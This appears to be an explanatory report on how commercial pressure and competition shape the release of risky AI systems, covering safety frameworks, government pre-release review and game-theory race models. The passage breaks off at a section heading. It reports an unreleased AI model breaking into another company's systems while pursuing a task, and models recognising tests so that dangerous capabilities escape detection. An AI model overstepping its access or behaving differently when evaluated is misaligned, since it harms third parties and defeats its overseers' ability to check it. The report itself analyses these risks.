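# How commercial pressure and shutdown threats shape decisions to release risky AI systems

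## What a company decides when it releases an AI system

In a release decision, a company chooses whether to make an AI system available, when, to whom and with what safeguards. These decisions matter most at the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Their executives decide without fully knowing what their systems can do. They are usually also under pressure from investors who want revenue, a rival about to launch, or a government that wants early access or a delay. Sometimes the survival of the company or the project is at stake too.

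In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from AI isn't fixed, but depends on choices by the people who build the systems and the societies that govern them. Amodei runs Anthropic, so this view is convenient for him. But a narrow version of it is hard to dispute, because a model that answers any question about nerve agents is more dangerous than the same model behind a good filter.

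### The range of options

People tend to talk about release as if it were a switch. A company actually has at least six settings to choose from.

| Option | Who can use the system | What the company can still take back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No release | The people who train and test it | Everything, including the model itself |
| Internal use only | The company's staff and its own AI agents | Access |
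| Vetted partners | Organisations that the company has picked | Access, one partner at a time |
| Hosted service with safeguards | A limited circle of customers, through the company's servers and filters | Access and individual features |
| General availability | Anyone who signs up | Access, at a cost to customers who have built on it |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable computers | Nothing |

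Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the company, remove its safeguards and pass it on, so publishing the weights is the only step on the list that a company cannot reverse. Theft has the same effect, which is why Anthropic's safety rules treat both stolen weights and misuse of the product as dangers.

Companies often change who can use a model. Cyprus Mail reported that OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners in June 2026, sharing their details with the US authorities, and opened it to the public in July. According to the same report, Anthropic abruptly disabled its most advanced hosted models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all users in June after a US export control order. Withdrawing access does not undo what users have already done with a model. For example, an attacker who had used it to find a way into a hospital's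 network would still know that way in.

Restricting a model to internal use guards against misuse by outsiders, but it does much less about a model that causes trouble on its own. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while trying to complete a task. OpenAI afterwards acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out different safeguards for three stages: sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, close monitoring when the company's own staff use a model, and protection against misuse at scale once outsiders use it.

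### What the company knows, and what it does not

A system's safety profile is what people know and do not know about the harms it can cause with its safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an attempt at a written profile. One chapter covers misalignment, which is when a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It then lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

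Some entries in a profile are known defects. Users can "jailbreak" chatbots, meaning they can get around the safeguards with cleverly worded requests. Anthropic has warned that making any model fully robust against this is "probably impossible", so every company that releases a chatbot does so knowing it has this weakness.

Other entries are only suspected. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had to decide how to act before anyone had shown whether the models gave such help.

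A company may also release a system with risks that nobody has tested for. Suppose it tests a medical chatbot thoroughly in English and then releases it worldwide. The company does not know whether the chatbot gives dangerous dosages in Amharic, and its test results will not show that this was left untested. If a summary lists only the problems found, an outside reader cannot distinguish an untested risk from one that was tested for and not found. A company in a hurry can therefore keep the list short by testing less. Even diligent testing has become less reliable because, as Bengio and colleagues note, models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could escape detection before release.

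Residual risk is the risk that remains after the safeguards have done their work. Some invented numbers help here. Say that one conversation in ten million gives somebody real help towards a serious crime, and that users hold a hundred million conversations a day. Without safeguards the expected number of such cases is

100,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 10 a day.

If attackers try to misuse a system ten times a day, a filter that catches 90 per cent of attempts still lets one through. No filter catches everything, and the 90 per cent is an estimate from tests against attackers who keep changing their methods. A company can rule out harm from a system's use only if nobody uses it, and the Hugging Face break-in shows that withholding a system from release may not prevent its use.

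Calling a system "safe" means judging that its remaining risk is below some threshold. Measurement can help estimate that risk but can't determine the threshold, which depends on how bad the harm is, what the system is good for and who gets to weigh the two. The companies' own rules depend on words such as "sufficiently" and "significantly", which people under pressure can interpret generously without breaking the rules.

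### Who takes part and who bears the harm

Executives normally make the final decision to release an AI system. A board oversees them, and safety staff run the tests and recommend safeguards. Investors supply the money, cloud suppliers rent out the computers used to train and run models, and customers decide whether the product earns anything. Governments may ask for access, changes or a delay.

Outside testers have recently gained a larger role. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire that will let them examine unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the testers get evidence and a chance to publish what they find. Outsiders used to have much less than this, but the testers still don't get a vote on whether a model is released.

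Even basic facts about who does what at an AI company can be hard to establish. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a dispute over whether OpenAI still had the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI said it still existed.

Many of the people a bad release can hurt have no part in the decision to release. Customers at least chose the product, but the patients of a hospital that criminals attack with an AI system's help did not, and Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. Economists call this an externality, meaning harm from a decision that falls on people who had no part in it and whom the decider does not compensate.

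A company pays for safeguards, but strangers get much of the benefit. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20 per cent more computing. A company short of computers could have sold that capacity. Courts can make the company pay for some of the harm it causes. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and OpenAI may win this one.

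### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's own published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards before training or release continues. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most of these frameworks are voluntary, but a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of them into law.

The basic design is an if-then rule. The company describes a dangerous capability in advance, such as the ability to guide an amateur through making a pathogen, then tests each new model for it. If the model has the capability, or if testers cannot rule it out, the company must add safeguards that match the danger and check that they work. Someone with authority then approves the release, asks for more work or refuses. If a model hides the capability or the testers miss it, the rule does not require the added safeguards.

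The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could create unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during its development, whether or not it plans a release.

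OpenAI went through these steps in public with its 2026 model Astra. In early August it announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, which means roughly that a model can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. It paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts. It also promised to have government agencies and independent organisations evaluate the model's cyber capabilities before deployment. On September 1, less than four weeks after it announced these precautions, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that further tests showed the model did meet the Critical threshold, the first it had placed at that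 level.

At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient. Its recommendations range from approving deployment to demanding stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The company's executives, who also answer for revenue, can accept or reject these recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result.

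OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In late September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally, this documentation would be a "safety case", the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that the aviation and nuclear power industries use. OpenAI was then still working on a framework to codify the practice.

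Anthropic changed its rules more fundamentally. Under the May 2025 text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, permission to deploy a model depended on test results. The company could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the next threshold, or if the required safeguards were in place and a follow-up assessment was complete. The policy was already somewhat flexible, since Anthropic could rely on interim measures when it could not put the full safeguards in place immediately.

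Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, effective July 8) is looser in form but still pairs thresholds with safeguards. A model reaches the lowest weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For such models, Anthropic commits to maintaining what it calls ASL-3 protections, which include programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, access controls, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and measures against theft of the weights. Some thresholds include numbers. For example, Anthropic will treat AI research as automated if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation.

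The third version, from February 2026, is the first to separate Anthropic's own plans from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. For a model that could stand in for the rare experts needed to design novel weapons, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider set of uses. It recommends that the industry meet a higher standard, at which even well-funded teams would be unlikely to jailbreak the model or steal it. Anthropic writes of its industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In the same rewrite, it dropped an earlier pledge to pause, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

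Anthropic has replaced a fixed permission rule with periodic Risk Reports, in which it explains whether it believes a model's benefits justify its risks, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi found points in version 3.0 at which the chief executive, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could veto big advances in capability, but concluded that the document was "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". That seems an accurate description of the text, though the goals are at least specific enough to check. One was to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists this goal as completed in October, but that is the company's own assessment.

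### Government access before release in the United States

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which set up a voluntary process for the US government to examine powerful models early. The order directs several agencies to build a classified test of cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and a developer can ask for that decision while a model is still in development. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get access next.

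The 30 days come before release to those partners, so the government's turn falls between internal use and the first outside users, well ahead of a public launch. The classified test concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model could have alarming biological capabilities and still not be covered.

The order does not require companies to get a licence or to take part. An earlier draft set a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. OpenAI said within days that it would comply (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). Officials finalised the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. By mid-October, outsiders still could not tell which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

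Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* says more cautiously that taking part may prove nearly mandatory, because a company that declines risks its reputation and the attention of national security officials. The launch of GPT-5.6 supports this suspicion. OpenAI delayed it in June at the government's request and, according to Axios, launched it in July after the administration approved a broad release, all before the voluntary framework was final. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, objected in particular to giving officials a say in who gets early access, which he thought could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

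## How competition lowers the safety a developer chooses

An extra month of testing costs a developer a month's revenue. If a rival is about to launch something similar, the developer may also lose the market by waiting. Two companies can therefore end up releasing earlier than either would like, even when both understand the danger. Economists have built formal models of this process, and a few researchers have had people, and later language models, play a game based on such models. The formal models give good reason to think competition could have this effect, but the experiments are weaker evidence than their titles suggest.

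### Two firms and one prize

Suppose two firms are about to release competing systems. Whoever wins the market earns 100, but a serious accident leaves both with nothing, perhaps because the government then bans such products. Each firm either tests fully or cuts its testing short. A fully tested system adds one percentage point to the risk of an accident, and a system whose testing was cut short adds nine. If both firms make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one cuts its testing short, it launches first and wins 80 per cent of the time.

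| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A tests fully** | 49 each (accident risk 2%) | A gets 18, B gets 72 (risk 10%) |
| **A cuts testing** | A gets 72, B gets 18 (risk 10%) | 41 each (risk 18%) |

If only one firm cuts safety, it expects a payoff of 72 (100 × 0.80 × 0.90), and its careful rival expects 18 (100 × 0.20 × 0.90).

If developer B tests fully, developer A gets 72 by cutting testing and 49 by testing fully. If B cuts testing, A gets 41 by cutting it too and only 18 by testing fully. A does better by cutting in both cases. B faces the same payoffs, so both cut and each gets 41, though each would have gotten 49 if both had tested fully.

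Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither defected. Neither firm has misjudged the risk. Both would support a law requiring every firm to test fully, but a voluntary promise to test wouldn't hold because each would gain by breaking it.

The table covers only what happens to the two firms and excludes externalities, such as harm to patients or bystanders. Accident risk has risen from 2 to 18 per cent, yet each firm has lost only 8 of its 49.

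### What the formal models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known model of an AI race, describes several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that no disaster follows. A disaster leaves everybody with nothing.

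How hard the teams race depends on what they call enmity, a number from 0 to 1 for how bad a team thinks a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins. At 1 it thinks losing is as bad as the disaster itself. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, give the solution for the case in which every team knows every other team's capability. If the leader is ahead by Δ and enmity is e, the winner's safety level is

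s = Δ / e, or 1 if Δ is at least as large as e.

The formula follows from the runner-up's incentive to overtake. If the leader's safety is s, the runner-up would have to drop its own below s − Δ to win, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up gains by overtaking only if s − Δ is larger than (1 − e)s, or equivalently if s is larger than Δ/e. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as Δ/e, but no higher, without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With a lead (Δ) of 0.2 and enmity (e) of 0.5, the winner's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If enmity rises to 1, the chance is 80 per cent.

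Bova and colleagues also give a formula for the average risk when nobody knows in advance how capable the teams will be. With two teams, enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the risk is 42 per cent. Halving the enmity lowers it to 23 per cent, and having five teams instead of two raises it to 67 per cent. If capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, so that cutting safety matters more than skill, even two teams face an average risk of 83 per cent. Bova and colleagues use the model to support a pledge by every developer to give much of any enormous profit to good causes. Losing would then be less bad for a firm, which has the same effect as lower enmity, provided the firms believe the winner would pay.

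Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that risk can rise when teams know more about each other. One explanation is that a team that knows it is narrowly behind can tell exactly how much safety it must give up to get ahead. In their model, though, each team chooses once and cannot react to the others' choices.

The teams also have no way to leave the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines whether they would want to. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, more of the total goes to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a critical market size, which seems to mean a number of firms, the firms keep racing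 even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

A small calculation shows how it can be rational for firms to build AGI even when they would all prefer that nobody did. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner, every firm loses 300 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent. The winner's expected payoff is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20, so every firm would be better off if nobody built it. But if the others are going to build it anyway, a firm that stays out still faces the catastrophe and expects −90. If it joins as one of four equal competitors, and its joining barely changes the risk, it expects 70/4 − 90 = −72.5, so joining is the less bad choice. As Dziuda put it in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

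This is one explanation of why executives warn about AI while spending billions to build it, and why they may ask for regulation of the whole industry, even if they aren't especially public-spirited. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI. In a market with few firms, it can also lower the risk, because some of the extra goes to safety, but above the critical market size it raises the risk. In this model, a government that subsidised computing for a crowded field would therefore raise the risk.

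### When a firm would stop

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study a race over time between two firms that can watch each other. Each firm develops its technology at a steady speed until it stops, and it can't start again. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. A disaster would end both firms' profits for good, and the hazard, the rate at which such a disaster arrives, is higher when the leading technology is more advanced. The danger comes from developing the technology further, so it ends once both firms stop, and they keep earning from the technology they have.

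A firm in this position compares two rates. Developing a little longer raises all its future profits by some percentage, but it also puts them all at risk. It should continue as long as

proportional gain in profit > hazard.

If another month of development would raise profits by 3 per cent but carries a 1 per cent chance of ruin, the firm's expected profits are 1.03 × 0.99 ≈ 1.02 times their current level, so it continues developing. If the chance of ruin is 4 per cent, they are 1.03 × 0.96 ≈ 0.99 times that level, so it should stop.

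This comparison takes the rival's technology as fixed at today's level. If the rival is also advancing, a firm that reasons this way overestimates the profit from continuing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, when firms see each other's decisions immediately, neither goes beyond the point at which even this optimistic comparison favours stopping. The leading firm also develops the technology at least as far as a monopolist would.

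The limit depends on two conditions, one of which is that firms quickly detect when a rival stops. A firm is willing to stop at the threshold because its rival will see this and stop too. If detection is slow, the first firm to stop may fall far behind before the other responds, and it can become rational for both to race until disaster. If detection is faster but still imperfect, both firms eventually stop, but each would prefer the other to stop first, so they overshoot the threshold.

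The other condition is trust, meaning how strongly each firm believes that its rival is rational rather than the kind that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no firm can gain by changing only its own) ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, stopping at once and racing until disaster are both possible. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Better detection doesn't always help at intermediate trust, because a firm that expects to learn quickly of its rival's stop may wait for the rival to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping at once works again only when detection becomes fast enough.

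In a later paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of that research. If the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting mutual restraint is not. If it is intermediate, both are possible. If it is high, firms pace themselves and racing is no longer an equilibrium. Faster safety research and more patient firms also favour restraint.

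Fudenberg and Koh extend their analysis to hidden capabilities by supposing that an AI model earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to rivals only some time after a firm builds it. The longer this lag, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival reacts, and the more tempting it is to break away. Keeping a powerful model for internal use instead of releasing it can make rivals less willing to slow down if they don't know about it, even though it may look cautious. This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge of rivals is dangerous, but the teams in that study can't respond to what they learn, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can. Real developers do respond to one another, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide.

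In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates the size of these effects by modelling three AI developers racing from systems that automate machine-learning engineering to systems that outperform human scientists in every field. In the model, developers that race get there in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that slows all of them, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 per cent. Requiring every developer to spend a quarter of its computing on safety, without slowing the race, lowers the chance only to 54 per cent.

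Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and tuned his model so that racing developers would put half their computing into capability research. No setting of the model produces that split if the race takes less than about 13 months. His results are not a forecast, and the comparisons between policies are more useful than the percentages. In the model, when one developer slows down alone, its rivals slow only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit of a common rule. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so each company would gain as much from going faster as before.

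### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination problem?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if all his competitors paused too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh recount the exchange and write that it suggests each firm wants to slow down if the others do.

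The answers fit a prisoner's dilemma as well as a coordination problem, because in both, each side prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race. A more revealing question would have been whether Hassabis would continue in secret if he knew everyone else had stopped. He would in a prisoner's dilemma, but not in a coordination problem, where the danger of continuing would outweigh the advantage.

The two firms from the start of this section can be in either situation. Suppose cutting tests is much more dangerous than before, so that accident risk is 40 per cent if one firm cuts and 60 per cent if both do. A firm that cuts alone expects 100 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 48, slightly less than the 49 it gets when both test. But if its rival cuts, a firm gets 20 by cutting too and only 12 by testing. Each firm therefore wants to do whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters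 who can catch a stag together but will settle for rabbits if either doubts the other.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, works out when a race to superintelligence changes from one game to the other. Call the value of winning W, the badness of disaster D, and the chance that the winner loses control of its AI q. If neither side builds, both get 0. A side that builds alone expects (1 − q)W − qD. That is better than 0 only if

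q < W / (W + D).

Below this value the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it a stag hunt. If disaster is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 50 per cent risk of disaster. It falls to 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. The author points out that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk of disaster at 10 per cent or more, so by their own estimates a pause could be stable once each side was sure the other would pause too.

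The essay responds to people who think no such agreement could last. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead of a few months could be decisive and that breaking out of a treaty would be too easy. The commentator Hunter Ash added that a country can keep nuclear weapons in reserve to retaliate, but a side that holds back on AGI has nothing to retaliate with if the other side builds it. The essay argues that fear of losing, however strong, can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because the formula for the crossover between the two doesn't include how bad losing would be.

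That is correct, but Ash's worry still applies in another form. In a stag hunt each side still has to decide whether to trust the other, and it needs more trust the worse losing would be. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of disaster, and disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is exactly as bad as winning is good, pausing is the better choice for a side that thinks its rival is at least 44 per cent likely to pause. If losing is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 62 per cent. A treaty between two such sides needs weaker penalties than it would in a prisoner's dilemma, but it needs very good verification.

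The two sides may also disagree about the risk. An executive who puts it at 1 per cent can be in a prisoner's dilemma, preferring to race whatever the rival does. A rival who puts it at 20 per cent can be in a stag hunt, preferring to hold back as long as the executive does too. The rival then can't rely on the executive to hold back, however well they monitor each other, because the executive sees little to fear. Reaching an agreement therefore depends partly on persuading people that the danger is real.

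The prisoner's dilemma probably describes most release decisions better than the stag hunt does. The stag hunt requires a potential disaster so large and so widely shared that a firm would fear it even without competitors. A chatbot that gives someone a wrong dosage or helps a thief break into a company does not ruin its maker's rivals, and usually not its maker. The stag hunt fits decisions about the most dangerous systems, where one firm's mistake could put every firm out of business.

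### Buyers, liability and reputation

Competition can also reward care. A bank that buys a coding assistant will pay more for one that doesn't break its systems, and it may switch suppliers after a week of failures. In the first example, cutting tests was worthwhile because the faster firm won 80 per cent of the time. If customers valued reliability enough that the faster firm won less than about 54 per cent of the time, both firms would do better to test fully. Whether real markets come near that figure is an empirical question that the race models do not help much to answer. Gan's model, for instance, does not include customers among the things developers compete for.

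Commercial demand for reliability does more for ordinary product quality than for protection against misuse, because buyers reward only what they can notice. A bank that uses an AI coding assistant will find out quickly if the assistant writes faulty code. It has no easy way to find out whether the same model would help a stranger design a pathogen, and it doesn't lose money if the model would.

Liability is meant to fill that gap by charging the firm for harm to others. In the first example, cutting tests gains a firm 23, whether its rival tests (72 − 49) or cuts (41 − 18). It also raises the firm's own contribution to accident risk by eight percentage points. A firm that had to pay damages X for an accident it caused would test fully if

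0.08 × X > 23, so X > 287.5.

So the damages would have to be almost three times the prize. They would also fall due soon after the accident had destroyed that prize, when the firm might have little left. Courts can't collect more than a company has, so the threat of a larger award adds no deterrent unless the law makes companies carry insurance. Liability also depends on somebody proving which system caused the harm. It still encourages safety, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint is easier to sustain if firms bear some of the losses a disaster causes to society.

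The prospect of losing customers after an accident deters a firm from taking risks, much as a fine would. This deterrent is stronger for an established company with many long contracts than for a newcomer, and a firm that expects to close anyway may have almost nothing to lose. The deterrent also weakens when the public blames the whole industry for one company's accident, because careful firms then bear some of the loss that would otherwise fall on the careless one.

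### People in a simulated AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tried to test whether real people respond to a race as these models predict. They recruited participants online and paired them up to play companies in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps. Choosing Unsafe also earned more points in that round. Each player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 points if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6.

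A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one, so the average length was nine. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. Only a winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe. If the maximum was 60 per cent, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 per cent risk.

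The experimenters varied only the maximum. The expected earnings below follow from the rules, assuming a race of average length. The share of Unsafe choices excludes the first round.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Expected points if both always play Safe | Expected points if both always play Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 59 | 27 |
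| 90% | 136 | 56% | 59 | 7 |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often at 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and a person's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe play. Neither prediction was correct. People played Unsafe just as often at 90 per cent as at 60 per cent, even though two players who always played Unsafe at 90 per cent could expect to lose almost everything.

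People played Unsafe more often in the 10 per cent version, but the researchers added that version after seeing earlier results and recruited its players later. Of its 97 players, 67 were South African, compared with only 24 of the 105 in the 60 per cent version. The difference between the risk levels is not statistically significant in the main regressions, which adjust for nationality and other characteristics.

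After their predictions failed, the researchers looked for patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. This exploratory analysis produced the findings that gave the paper its title. The clearest pattern was that people tended to copy their rival. For a player who had just played Safe in an evenly balanced race, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. Players who began with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

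The evidence that falling behind leads players to take more risks is weaker. In the fullest version of the regression, players who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. The p-value was 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect.) When the regression left out the player's first-round choice, the p-value was 0.113, which is not significant. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate is reversed, with those who were ahead more likely to choose it again. Simpler versions of the regression, which estimate a single effect of position across all situations, do not show that trailing players took more risks.

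Even the evidence for copying is weaker than it first looks. The researchers also ran the type of regression they had registered in advance, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others. In that regression, the estimated effect of the rival's last move was less than half as large and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Part of the apparent copying may come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks from the start, or had already been influencing each other for several rounds. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating the associations as causes, although their title uses the causal word "drives".

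They also built an evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread through a population by imitation. At 10 per cent risk, the model favours always playing Unsafe; at 60 per cent, starting Unsafe and then copying the rival; and at 90 per cent, starting Safe and then copying the rival. To match what people did, the researchers had to make imitation very weak and add a lot of random behaviour. With the stronger imitation they used as a reference, the model predicts Unsafe play in about 2 per cent of choices at the highest risk, whereas people chose it more than half the time.

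### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the two-player race. Fernández Domingos and Han were among the co-authors, so the study extends their own work and is not an independent check. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, while the models ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The rate was 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5.

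GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54 per cent, but the rival's last move, which was the best predictor of a human player's next move, did little to predict GPT-5.4-nano's. Claude Opus 5 averaged 33 per cent because it played Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. People varied much more. When the researchers sorted all the games into eleven common patterns, human players appeared in every one, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

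A sentence in the prompt could affect how a model played more than the rules of the game did. Pham and colleagues told some models that they represented an executive with a certain attitude to risk. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured appetite for risk had almost no connection with how they played. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a description in the prompt is an instruction, unlike a person's attitude. Still, the result suggests that a company that lets AI agents make competitive decisions could get reckless or cautious ones depending on a few words in the prompt.

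It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested understanding on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model than the seven in the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out how the race stood after a move only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected earnings correctly only 17 per cent of the time. The seven models may well do better, but nobody gave them the same test, so a low rate of Unsafe play could reflect caution, good arithmetic or avoidance of the word "unsafe".

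The researchers also tried races with three, four and five players, using two of the models. Adding players did not steadily increase Unsafe play in either model. Extra players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompts, so this result is only weak evidence against the prediction that more competitors mean more danger.

### From the laboratory to the company

Every participant in the human experiment had a rival, and the prize for coming first was always the same. The experiment therefore can't show how much safety people would have chosen without competition. That comparison matters most for claims about commercial pressure. A direct test would give some participants no rival, or a smaller prize, and leave the risk of a setback unchanged.

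The game's incentives also differ from those in the models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model and both of Fudenberg and Koh's, a disaster hurts everyone, but in the experiment a setback hurt only the winner, and the loser kept what it had earned. Players had reason to fear a rival's recklessness only because it might lose them the prize. The experiment also didn't test whether people take fewer risks to protect strangers, because no outsiders could be harmed.

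Participants knew the exact risk of each choice, whereas a company has to estimate the risk of a release from tests that may have missed something, and people who want to launch can dispute the estimate. They can also dispute what counts as cutting corners, which participants could not do because their two buttons were labelled SAFE and UNSAFE. Executives answer to boards, safety staff, lawyers and customers, who can hold them back or push them on. Executives can also talk to their rivals, within the limits of competition law, while participants could only watch each other's moves.

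The players also had little at stake. Losing the prize meant losing £2 after about 20 minutes, and someone with so little to lose may gamble out of boredom. An executive deciding about a real launch may have billions of dollars and a career at stake, and could be far more careful or far more desperate. The experiment can't show which. Records of companies that actually shortened their tests are messier evidence, but the people making those decisions had something to lose.

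## Releases made under commercial pressure

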